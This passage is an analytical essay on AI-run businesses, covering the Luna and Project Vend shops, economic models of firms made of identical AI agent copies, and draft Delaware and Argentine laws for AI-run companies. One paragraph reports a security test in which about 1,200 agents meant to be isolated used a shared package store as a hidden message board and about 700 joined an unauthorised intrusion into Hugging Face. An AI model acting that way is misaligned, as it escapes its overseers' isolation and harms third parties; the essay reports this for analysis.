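In April Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders rightly thought unlikely. The SFGate reporter found that by mid-September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. If the balance keeps falling by $7,000 or $8,000 a month, the money will run out little more than a year after the opening, before the three-year lease ends.

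The real losses are probably larger, because the published balance seems to leave out some costs. Suppose the shop has two full-time assistants at $20 an hour, who would cost about $6,900 a month before payroll taxes. If the $100,000 also has to cover the AI, which costs more than the shop takes in, little more than $1,000 a month is left for rent and stock, not enough to rent a shop in Cow Hollow. If it does not have to cover the AI, Andon Labs is paying for it separately.

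Some of the losses come from Luna's mistakes. KTVU mentions muddled staff schedules and large, unnecessary orders, and Bloomberg titled its report *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm through an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026) notes that Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The café also loses money. Andon Labs blames high rents and wages for part of the losses at both places, says the agents improve with each new model, and expects a profit eventually.

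Many new boutiques with human managers lose money in their first six months, so the losses don't show that Luna is a worse manager than a person. To compare them, Andon Labs would have to give a human manager the same budget and staff in a similar street. The fact that the shop is still open is also weak evidence of how well Luna manages it, because Andon Labs says it did not open the shop to make money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except marketing Andon Labs, which in September began inviting other businesses to join a waiting list for its software.

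Andon Market's weak sales are more significant because the shop had so much publicity. The New York Times put it on the front page, which is publicity no ordinary gift shop could afford, and some visitors came only to see the AI. Yet the SFGate reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. When Felix spoke to IEEE Spectrum an hour into a shift, two customers had come in and neither had bought anything.

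Supervision, by contrast, makes the agents look safer than they are. An employee stopped the onion contract before anyone signed it, and Claudius could not buy anything without asking a person. A business that let its agents spend money unsupervised might have signed the contract and been taken to court for breaking the law on onions.

### Who owns the shops

Neither Claudius nor Luna owns anything, although Claudius's instructions called it an owner and Andon Market's website describes the shop as "AI-owned" and Luna as its owner.

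| | Project Vend | Andon Market |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Anthropic's offices | Andon Labs signed the lease |
| Stock and equipment | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Andon Labs |
| Employment contracts | The agents have no power to hire | Andon Labs employs the people Luna chose |
| Losses | Whichever company put up the money | Andon Labs, perhaps with help from Anthropic |
| Switching off the agents | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Presumably Andon Labs, which runs the software |

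The entry about help from Anthropic is based on Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026), which calls the shop "Anthropic-backed" but doesn't give an amount.

By the ownership test, the firm in each case is the company behind the agent. Luna may spend the $100,000 as it likes, just as a manager may spend a budget. It becomes clear who has residual control when something unplanned happens, as when Claudius gave Mihir the top job and the experimenters took it back. The legal test leads to a similar conclusion, since Anthropic and Andon Labs are legal persons, and the reports name Andon Labs, not a separate company for the shop, as tenant and employer.

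Andon Market passes the test of divided work even under Barnard's definition, which requires at least two people, because it has several human workers. Luna divides and assigns the tasks, Andon Labs rewards the staff with wages, and the staff supply some of the information Luna lacks. In Project Vend the agents divided work too, so whether they formed an organisation depends on whether software can be a member of one. But even with three agents the shop relied on people to fill the fridge, and in the first phase it paid for their work by the hour, as a customer pays a contractor.

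The two shops differ most clearly on the authority test. In Project Vend, Seymour Cash gave orders to Claudius, which had never agreed by contract to obey anyone. At Andon Market, Felix has agreed to take orders for pay, as Coase requires, but his contract is with Andon Labs. Luna directs him on the company's behalf, as a human store manager would, and he can ignore its instructions about the stockroom as long as Andon Labs doesn't object. Felix would still have an employer and the shop would still have a lease if Andon Labs switched Luna off, but Luna could not keep either if Andon Labs went bankrupt.

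## A company made of copies: whether identical AI agents have a division of labour

Project Vend's AI chief executive ran on the same model as the shopkeeper it supervised, and the two shared many blind spots. A business could even consist entirely of copies of one agent. Smith's pin-makers came to differ because each practised a different job, but copies stay identical unless somebody retrains them, so it is not obvious what they gain by splitting a job.

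In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg, all of Google DeepMind, include a firm of this kind in an economic model of people and AI. They assume that copies gain as much from dividing work as people do, and most of what follows depends on whether that assumption is right.

### A firm of seven copies

The model separates competence, which is how well an agent does its tasks, from coordination, which is how well it works with others. More competent members raise a firm's output at any size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its members start to interfere with one another's work.

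In a firm with *m* members, output per member is

*L* × e^(*φm*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* ÷ (1 + *m*)

Here *L* is competence and e is about 2.718. *φ* sets the gain from dividing work, which rises quickly while the firm is small and then levels off. Coordination ability, *y*, sets how much members gain by building on their colleagues' work. The division by 1 + *m* reflects that each member has to spread their attention over more colleagues as the firm grows.

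Adding members raises the logarithm of output per member at the rate *φ*/(1 + *m*)² through divided work, and lowers it at the rate (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*) through strained attention. These rates are equal at the best size, which is

*m*\* = *φ*/(1 − *y*) − 1

Competence does not appear in this formula, so better coders make a firm more productive but not larger.

Imas and colleagues set *φ* at 1.75 and start with human coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing. The product needs both skills, and the model weights the weaker one heavily, so a coder's competence is only 1.8. With coordination of 0.75, the best firm size is 1.75/0.25 − 1 = 6. A coder produces 3.6 alone and 5.0 in a firm of six. Twelve coders produce 59.5 in two firms of six, but 57.2 in a single firm of twelve.

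Each copy in the AI-only firm has a competence of 1.69 and a coordination of 0.78, the averages for the 14 people in the example. The firm's best size is 7.007 copies, which produce 4.95 each. By the same formula, a copy working alone would produce about 3.5. Each copy costs 1 to run, so a unit of output costs 0.29 from a lone copy and 0.20 from a firm of seven. Competition would therefore drive out the lone copies.

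People can gain from combining different skills. If three coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing join three writers with the reverse scores, the team averages 5 at both, and output per person rises to 13.8. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence". It lets a team of people outperform an AI that is about as competent as the average person. Copies can't gain this way because seven of them have the same average skills as one. If their competence rises from 1.69 to 12, each produces 35.2 instead of 4.95, but the best firm still has seven copies.

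Better coordination makes the firm larger. At *y* = 0.9 the best size is 16.5 copies, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Above 1 there is no best size, because output per copy keeps rising as the firm grows. With competence of 1.69 and *y* = 1.05, each copy would produce about 12 in a firm of a hundred copies, 15 in a firm of ten thousand and 19 in a firm of a million. Imas and colleagues find that in a very large market, a single giant firm would make nearly everything. In a small market, demand limits the firm's size, and further improvements can shrink it because fewer copies can supply everybody. They present these results as scenarios, not forecasts, and expect regulation, competition and limited capacity to stop a real firm from growing indefinitely.

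### When one copy does better alone

The figure of 1.75 is an illustration, not a measurement, and Imas and colleagues call their formula "a little 'ad hoc'". If copies gain less than people from dividing work, they may have no reason to form a team. The best size is one or less when *φ*/(1 − *y*) is at most 2, which means that

*φ* ≤ 2(1 − *y*)

For copies with *y* = 0.78, the threshold is 0.44. If *φ* is 0.4, the best size is about 0.8, so one agent working alone does best. With competence of 1.69, it produces 1.77, while two copies working together produce 1.73 each and seven produce 1.51 each.

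Because copies come in whole numbers, adding a second one raises output per copy only if *φ* is above about 2.43(1 − *y*), or 0.54 in this example, so the threshold of 0.44 is slightly cautious. The formula also includes part of the gain from dividing work in a lone agent's output, which makes it better suited to comparing team sizes than to comparing output at different values of *φ*.

| Coordination ability *y* | Best size if *φ* = 1.75 | Best size if *φ* = 0.4 | Value of *φ* at which the best size is one |
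|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 7.0 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.0 | 0.20 |
| 0.97 | 57.3 | 12.3 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 174 | 39 | 0.02 |

Below the threshold no organisation forms, but the business can still be large. Its owner could run a thousand copies, each serving one customer from start to finish without exchanging work with the others.

The table shows that good coordination can make a team worthwhile even if the gain from dividing work is small. Above *y* = 1, the firm grows even if *φ* is zero, because copies still gain by building on one another's results. In this model, a firm of copies might therefore become giant without any gain from the division of labour.

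### Why people specialise

Most reasons people specialise apply only weakly to copies. Practice is the clearest example. Someone who points pins all year gets faster, but a copy that has answered a thousand refund requests is no better at the next one unless somebody has saved what worked or retrained the model. Every other copy can then have the improvement too. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, expect firms to exploit this. Agents produce training data as they work, and the firm can spread what it learns from this data to all of them. This shared learning gives a firm a reason to run many agents, but not to keep any of them at one task.

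Copies don't saunter between jobs as Adam Smith's weaver did, but they do have to read the background to each new job. If a lawsuit comes with 50,000 words of correspondence, an agent that has already read it should keep working on that lawsuit. This is a reason to give one agent the whole case rather than divide it, because two agents sharing the case may both have to read the correspondence.

People also differ in talent, and nobody can learn everything a large business needs to know, so Garicano's beginners ask an expert. Copies all know the same things, so none of them can be the expert. If practice, talent and training were the only sources of *φ*, it would be close to zero for copies.

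### What copies can still divide

Copies can come to have different information as they work. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Suppose a takeover involves three million words of company records and the model can hold half a million. Six copies can each read a sixth and report what they found. One copy has then read about the pension fund and another about the patents, although both began with the same training. The case for splitting the records weakens as context windows get longer.

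Working in parallel saves time. If a client needs an answer tomorrow, seven copies may be worth more than one copy that takes a week, even if the seven use more computing power in total. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. Ten agents would produce about three to five times as much as one. They add that the estimates probably understate the economic value of teams because they ignore speed. In very large firms, *y* in their formula corresponds to Ord's power. If *y* were as low as Ord's estimates and *φ* were 1.75, the best team would have between two and five copies, not seven.

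A further reason is independent checking, since a copy that did not write a draft may notice a mistake that the writer misses. How much this helps depends on whether copies make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three copies gets a question wrong 10 per cent of the time and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If they always err together, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same as a single copy. Hadfield and Koh warn that copying an agent within and between firms may produce correlated mistakes. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using redundancy and consensus to make AI systems reliable, a method whose success depends on how independent the errors are.

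Voting is not a division of labour, because all three copies do the same job. Reviewing another agent's draft is a separate job, but agents may do it badly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports case studies of agents that had to estimate the probability of an outcome. In one team, criticism from the other agents suppressed a correct minority view. In another, the agents worked in sequence, and the later ones answered confidently without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence.

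Babbage's argument about wages also applies to AI. Suppose a job has ten steps, two of them hard, and a large model costs $1 a step while a small one costs 10 cents. Using the large model for every step costs $10. Using it only for the two hard steps and the small model for the rest costs $2.80. Dividing the work saves $7.20, but the business is no longer made of copies because it uses two different models.

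Finally, an owner may divide work for safety, giving each agent different permissions even if this lowers output. One agent could read emails from strangers while another makes payments, so that a fraudulent email never reaches the agent that controls the money. The two can be copies with different passwords. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies the new failures that appear when agents hold private information and act for different people. For example, an agent may never discover that another could do the task, or may delegate a task and then not use the result.

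### Where teams helped and where they hurt

These reasons suggest that *φ* depends on the job. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six sets of tasks, both as single agents and in four kinds of team with at most four members. Each team used one model, so its members were copies.

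In an independent team, the agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers. In a centralised team, a lead agent handed out tasks and combined the results. Members of a decentralised team debated until they agreed, and a hybrid team had both a lead agent and direct messages between members. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions. The single agent received extra rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone.

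| Tasks | Success rate of a single agent | Best team, relative to a single agent | Worst reported team, relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line computing | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
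| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average effect of using a team was almost nothing, a fall of 0.3 per cent, but the effect varied very widely. Kim and colleagues read the agents' records to find out why. In the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and did not get far enough with any of them.

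The steps in each Minecraft task had to be done in order. A single agent made a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the recipe took an instant to look up and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything useful. The team then spent much of its budget on messages.

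The financial result is weaker evidence than it looks that copies gain from dividing work, because the independent teams, whose members never communicated, also did 57 per cent better than a single agent. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from making several separate attempts at the same question, and a smaller share from splitting the question among agents.

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, because there is little left to gain and coordination still uses resources. This is only a tendency. In the table, a decentralised team improved results on office tasks, where a single agent succeeded on 62.9 per cent, and a centralised team worsened them on command-line tasks, where a single agent succeeded on 34.4 per cent. Models have improved since these tests, so if the estimate still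 holds, teams would now help with fewer of these six sets of tasks, although they might help with harder ones.

Imas and colleagues also cite this study's figure that uncoordinated agents amplify errors 17.2 times. That figure is an estimate of the extra computing work caused by failures of coordination, so copies that work without supervision may waste a great deal of effort. When Kim and colleagues count failed tasks instead, teams fail only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

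### Why teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks for building teams. They identified 14 kinds of failure by studying 150 records closely. The teams failed at between 41 and 86.7 per cent of their tasks, depending on the framework.

Poor system design accounted for 44.2 per cent of the failures, such as agents disobeying the task's instructions or repeating completed steps. Another 32.3 per cent arose between agents, for example when one ignored what another had told it or failed to ask for clarification. The remaining 23.5 per cent came from poor checking of results. An agent working alone can also disobey instructions or repeat itself, so the overall failure rates are weaker evidence that AI agents coordinate badly than Imas and colleagues suggest.

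In one team, whose agents played roles in an imaginary software company, Cemri and colleagues gave the agent playing the chief executive the final say. The team's success rate rose by 9.4 per cent with the same underlying model. A rule about who decides can therefore matter even when the decision-maker is no cleverer than anyone else, which is what Hodgson would expect of an organisation. However, the models were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current agents.

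More recent work has not solved these problems. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studies how the number of agents affects software development, lists redundant outputs, too little diversity and rising coordination costs as explanations for the limits that earlier researchers found. The title refers to Frederick Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding people to a late project makes it later. Brooks's programmers had to explain the project to each newcomer. Copies have this problem too, but the lack of diversity is more specific to them, because a second copy is likely to try what the first has already tried.

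### Agents that learn to work separately

Better training might teach copies to divide work, but this has proved difficult. Imas and colleagues cite a September 2026 interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, which runs thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems. When OpenAI trains agents together, they easily settle into working independently instead of learning to share the job. Brown credits coordination between agents with less than 10 per cent of recent breakthroughs, and attributes the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for a long time.

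For example, suppose two agents each try to solve a whole problem and together score 60. If each solved half and they combined the halves, they would score 80. But if only one of them switches to doing half, the other has no use for the result, and the score drops to 50. Training that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score will leave both agents trying to solve the whole problem.

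Bylund's specialist bakers have the same difficulty, and the entrepreneur solves it by hiring all of them at once. The owner of the two agents can similarly assign each of them half the problem. The lead agent in Kim and colleagues' centralised teams divided work this way. The approach worked for finance but failed in Minecraft, so someone still has to know which jobs are worth dividing.

Agents sometimes coordinate when nobody wants them to. Imas and colleagues describe a security test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. The agents discovered a shared store of software packages and used it as a message board, posting 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents then took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of alignment in a group without tight control, and the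 agents did share false beliefs about how the test was grading them. But the episode also suggests that large numbers of agents can combine their efforts without a manager, although here they did not pursue a goal their owner had chosen.

### Whether the limits to firm size are human

Hadfield and Koh argue that the obstacles to a firm's growth seem "intrinsic" to humans but not to AI. People can put only part of what they know into words, and they do so slowly, whereas agents can exchange information almost instantly. Most people also dislike work, while a developer can try to design agents with no tendency to shirk. If agents coordinate better than people, Hadfield and Koh expect firms to grow larger and enter more industries, since an agent trained for one business may be useful in another.

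Koh's later paper with Imas and Legg develops the point about communication. Copies share the same internal representations and can hand over their complete working state, including whole codebases and everything in their context windows. A human coder leaving a project cannot hand over as much.

Kim and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They think a team of agents is always subject to a "coordination tax", because each agent loses some of what it knows when it compresses it into messages. Both descriptions can be accurate. An agent can send everything it has, but the receiving agent has limited room to process it. Suppose ten copies each build up a record of 20,000 words. If every copy reads all the others' records, each reads 180,000 words and the team reads 1.8 million. If they send 500-word summaries instead, each reads only 4,500 words, but any summary may omit the one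 detail that matters.

Sharing everything also removes part of the reason for having a team. If the copies split the job because it was too big for one context window, none of them can read the whole record.

One of Coase's limits on the firm was the owner's tendency to put people to the wrong use, which is separate from any failing of the workers. The lead agent that sent two copies to look up a recipe and check an inventory made this mistake, although no agent in the team was lazy or slow to communicate. Hadfield and Koh are probably right that AI weakens some limits, especially shirking. But the experiments so far show that agents have coordination costs of their own, and Imas and colleagues leave open the empirical question of whether *y* will ever exceed 1.

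### One worker or many

One could also argue that a company of copies has only one worker. No copy has a skill that the others lack or an interest that conflicts with theirs. The owner can run a copy for ten minutes, delete it, and use another just as well. Seven copies might do in a day what one copy would do in a week, just as a printer with seven nozzles does the work of a slower printer with one. On this view, adding copies makes a single worker faster, and the business has no more division of labour than a sole operator who works longer hours.

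The software results partly support this view. With roughly equal amounts of reasoning, the hybrid, centralised and decentralised teams fixed between 49 and 51 per cent of the problems, and a single agent fixed 52 per cent. For that kind of work, it hardly mattered whether one agent or several did the reasoning. Kim and colleagues also count an agent that criticises its own work as a single agent, because all its decisions happen in one loop. A copy that only rereads and criticises the same text is doing much the same thing.

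The argument fails when the copies know different things. The copy that has read about the pension fund cannot answer a question about the patents, and if it stops before reporting, the others have to read its share again. The copies have to pass information to one another, and they can misunderstand it, do the same work twice or, unlike a printer's nozzles, contradict each other. March and Simon expected an organisation's members to differ in the information they have, among other things.

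It therefore seems better to count workers by what each knows and does during the job than by the model they run on. Seven copies that answer separate customers are seven workers without an organisation, or one worker with a larger capacity; either description will do. Seven copies that split up the records of a takeover and combine their findings have a division of labour, even though they were interchangeable before they started. The same seven could have a division of labour in one job and not in another, even within a week.

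Imas and colleagues go further and recommend measuring a firm's size by counting both its employees and its rented AI agents. A translator who runs seven copies would then have a firm of eight, but that number does not show whether the copies work together. A more informative measure would be how often one copy uses another's results, which the owner could find in the agents' logs.

Even a real division of labour between copies satisfies only one of the four tests, and only if software can be a member of an organisation. A law that required a company to have several members would have to specify whether seven copies count as seven members, one or none.

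## Delaware and Argentina: proposed laws for companies run by AI

In 2026 officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted laws for companies run by AI. Neither draft treats copies of an agent as members. Delaware's allows exactly one member, which must be a human being or another company. Argentina's requires at least one human being or company. Under both drafts, software could run the business, but a human being or another company would own it.

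Delaware's choices matter because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered there, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

### The owner of a Delaware AI company

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. It would also create a "regulatory sandbox" for testing AICs, a supervised trial in which the state excuses participants from some of its rules.

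The part of the draft on companies lets an individual be the member of an AIC. But under the part on the trial, only entities organised under Delaware law may apply, and an individual does not count as an entity, so the translator could not apply in her own name. She would first have to register an ordinary Delaware company to own the AIC. An AIC may not own another AIC.

Her company would apply to a committee that includes the Attorney General and the state's Chief Justice and is chaired by the Secretary of State. The company would have to describe the risks to customers and the public, prove that both it and the AIC had enough capital, and swear that it could switch the agent off. The committee could then exempt it from particular laws, but only if the agency that enforces each law agreed. Applicants could not appeal a rejection.

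### What the AI manager may do

The member appoints the manager, which must be an AI agent. By contrast, *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that the directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must be human. The AIC's manager runs the business and is its legal agent, so it can commit the company to contracts. It can also decide to pay profits to the member. If an AIC loses its manager, the member has to run the business itself and appoint another AI agent within 30 days.

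The member keeps the powers that matter under the ownership test. It can retrain the agent or close the company, and only it may sue in the company's name to enforce the company's rights. An agent that noticed an unpaid invoice would have to ask the member to go to court. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC can sue "at the agent's direction", but the draft does not give the agent that power.

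The manager must document every action in a signed record. The member must keep the trial's business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after its participation ends. State officials may inspect these records, but the public may not see those that officials obtain, because the draft exempts them from Delaware's freedom of information law. Quinn considers this the big open question about the proposal.

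Many legal claims depend on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to prove for software. The draft therefore presumes that the agent and the company know anything the agent has stored or can derive from its training. It also presumes that the agent intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. A client suing over a contract the agent mistranslated would not have to prove what the agent actually knew or intended.

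### Who pays when the agent causes harm

An AIC must have enough capital for its business and be able to pay its debts as they fall due. Its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or securities that it can quickly turn into cash. The Secretary of State would set the minimum.

Suppose the minimum is $100,000. The translator's AIC has assets of $300,000, including $120,000 in cash, and owes $150,000. It meets both conditions, since its assets exceed $250,000. Then the agent mistranslates a clause and a court awards the client $400,000. The AIC now owes $550,000. If the creditors can claim only its assets and rank equally, each gets about 55 cents on the dollar, and more than $180,000 of the client's award goes unpaid.

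It is unclear whether the client would have to accept this. One clause protects the member from the company's debts, including claims "by way of contribution or otherwise". Another requires the member to keep adding capital so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, the second clause would make the translator's company pay in more than $350,000, enough to cover every debt. That would remove most of the protection of limited liability, so a court would probably look for a narrower reading. Even on the literal reading, the duty falls on her company, not on her. If her company had only $50,000, the client could not normally claim her flat for the rest.

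The member also cannot be held liable on the ground that the AIC was merely its agent or instrument, provided the AIC was adequately capitalised when the harm occurred. The trial judge in *Salomon* used a similar argument. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or allowed business that it should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. "Wilful" here includes conduct that the member should have known the law prohibited.

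### A trial with an end date

Before an AIC deals with a customer, it must disclose who owns it, that its owner has limited liability, that Delaware does not endorse it, when the test will end and where to complain. The draft limits tests to "counterparties", which it defines as entities, and this again excludes individuals. Taken literally, an AIC could translate documents for a law firm but not for an individual, and a shop like Andon Market could not sell candles to walk-in customers. The drafters may not have intended this, since the draft also refers to consumer protection.

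The official running the trial could suspend an AIC immediately, or order it to dissolve, with reasonable grounds to believe that its owner was about to break the law or harm Delaware residents. Each test would have to finish within 24 months. The trial could start up to six months after the bill became law and would last 30 months. The act would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it.

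Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, wrote the Fortune article on the AIC with John Nay, the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, which builds AI for legal and compliance work. According to the article, Norm Ai leads a public-private partnership that is developing the framework for industry's involvement. Patibanda-Sanchez is one of the proposal's chief advocates and would also supervise it, since her office would chair the committee, run the trial and set the minimum capital.

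On 26 October 2026, James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked Governor Matt Meyer for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn reported that in mid-November nobody had yet introduced the bill in Delaware's legislature. Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, writes that the bill has cleared a legislative subcommittee, which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone has formally introduced it. To pass, the bill would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house, because it imposes an annual tax of $1,000 on every AIC.

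### Argentina's two kinds of company

Argentina's bill is far wider. It would replace the companies law of 1972, and the government sent it to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to the law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. In the government's text, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), one article and one short section deal with companies run by AI, and each covers a different matter.

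The first, the "automated company", can be any type of company that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs neither employees nor other human resources for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its articles and put the word *Automatizada* in its name. It is liable with its own assets for harm that its systems cause. The article sets no additional capital requirement and doesn't require the company to keep logs or have a human supervisor. Under the bill's general rule, members can choose the amount of capital freely.

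The second is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, which the bill makes a separate type of company. A DAO runs wholly or partly according to a protocol, a set of technical and governance rules usually written as programs on a blockchain. For example, the protocol might pay out profits automatically whenever members vote for a payout. Members can hold their shares as digital tokens, but the system must record who owns each one. A company that only keeps its books on a blockchain does not qualify.

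An automated company therefore does not have to be decentralised. The translator could own every share in one and let an agent run it. A DAO's members could also vote on everything themselves, without using AI.

### President Milei's description and the text

President Javier Milei presented the reform as creating a "non-human corporation" run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) contrasts this with legal analyses of the draft, according to which even a DAO would need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person, and a promoter with unlimited liability for obligations at its formation. If money laundering rules apply, one of its representatives would also have to act as compliance officer.

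The bill's text supports most of this, but the promoter is a weaker safeguard than "unlimited liability" suggests. The promoter is whoever signs the founding document, and is liable only for the costs of setting up and registering the DAO. Once registered, the DAO takes over these obligations and releases the promoter from them. If the promoter hires a lawyer to draft the documents and registration fails, the lawyer can claim the promoter's own savings, but someone the protocol harms a year after registration cannot do so on this ground. The bill also requires the representative to be a *human* person but describes the promoter only as a person, so a company could probably be the promoter.

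The representative remains but is liable only for deliberate wrongdoing, abuse of powers, or breach of the law, the articles or instructions. If the protocol loses a customer's money without any such fault by the representative, the customer can recover money only from the DAO's assets.

The Next Web also writes that the bill would let AI agents own a company with no shareholders. The bill's text gives little support for this. The general definition of a company requires one or more persons to contribute something to it, and nothing in the bill makes an AI agent a person. The section on DAOs does not state a minimum number of members, which leaves some room for argument. But an automated company must have an owner, even if that owner is another company.

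Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation, told the Senate in June that there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). Critics in the same debate raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (Muñoz, 2026, *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*). The bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it on 11 August (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*). The committee was still hearing from experts later that month, and they disagreed (La Prensa, 2026, *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*).

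### A rival bill with a human in charge

Marcela Pagano, a member of Argentina's lower house, the Cámara de Diputados, accepts automated companies, but her bill, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*, would require each one to appoint at least one person living in Argentina. That person would answer for the lawful operation of its AI and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. If the post stayed empty for more than 30 days, the company would lose limited liability for obligations that arose during the vacancy, and directors and members who tolerated the vacancy would have to pay personally.

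Pagano's bill would also make larger or riskier automated companies insure against harm to outsiders, and would require records that let a court reconstruct important automated decisions. If a DAO operates anonymously, the people who actually controlled it or profited from it would have unlimited liability. Her slogan is "Argentina in 24 hours, but without ghost companies". There appears to be no report of a vote on either her bill or the government's.

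| | Delaware's AIC | Argentina's automated company | Argentina's DAO | Pagano's automated company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | One Delaware entity, during the trial | One or more persons | Identified members | Members, as in other companies |
| Human with a required role | The member's representative | None named in the article on automation | Legal representative | Responsible person living in Argentina |
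| That human's liability for harm by the AI | None from the role alone | Not applicable | Only for misconduct or breach of duty | Answers for the lawful operation of the AI |
| Money behind the company | Minimum capital | Its own assets | Its own assets | Its own assets, and insurance if large or risky |
| Human workers | Allowed but not required | Not needed for ordinary operation | Not mentioned | Not needed for everyday tasks |

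### Workers and divided work

None of these texts requires a division of labor. The Delaware draft would let one AI agent manage an AIC and do all its work, and would treat that company the same as one with seven agents or seventy employees. The only person it requires to be at an office during business hours works for the registered agent, the outside firm that accepts legal papers for the company.

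Argentina's bill defines a company as one or more persons "in organised form", meaning that the company follows one of the legal types in the bill. The wording recalls the Italian business tax, but a judge would not have to examine a company's equipment or staff to decide whether it is organised.

The article on automated companies defines them partly by their lack of human workers. Andon Market would not qualify, because it needs its human staff. The translator's company would not qualify while she revised the drafts, but it might once she stopped. By the test of divided work, the organisation would then have lost its last human member. If the company qualified under the proposed Argentine law, a word would be added to its name.

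### A company without members

Both governments assume that somebody will own the company. In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do without an owner under existing law. A founder forms a limited liability company and signs an operating agreement that makes the company do whatever a certain program decides. She transfers the program and some money to the company, and then resigns as its only member, or owner. Although the program is not a legal person and owns nothing, it controls the company, which is a legal person and owns property.

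Under the uniform act on which many American states have based their laws, a limited liability company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member, unless somebody joins in time. Bayern's company could therefore trade for about three months, after which it could only pay its debts and distribute what was left. He argued that the founder's agreement could override this rule, because the act does not list it among those that an agreement may not change, but a judge might well be reluctant to agree. Another suggestion is to have two companies own each other, so that neither is ever without a member.

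Delaware's draft blocks both routes for AICs, because an AIC dissolves as soon as it has no member and cannot be a member of another AIC. El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina* explains that Argentina's existing law also does not provide for a company without persons, whether these are human beings or legal persons that human beings represent.

Nay and his co-author made a similar argument to Bayern's in a 2023 essay in *Science*. They argued that the law of several states does not clearly prevent an AI from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay now presents the AIC as a safer alternative to leaving that possibility open.

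### A target with assets

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". The victim of an AI's mistake would know whom to sue, and the company would have some money to put towards damages. They expect AI commerce to happen anyway, and to move offshore if no American state gives it a legal form. Milei has also argued that regulators could supervise a named company more easily than software with no recognised status.

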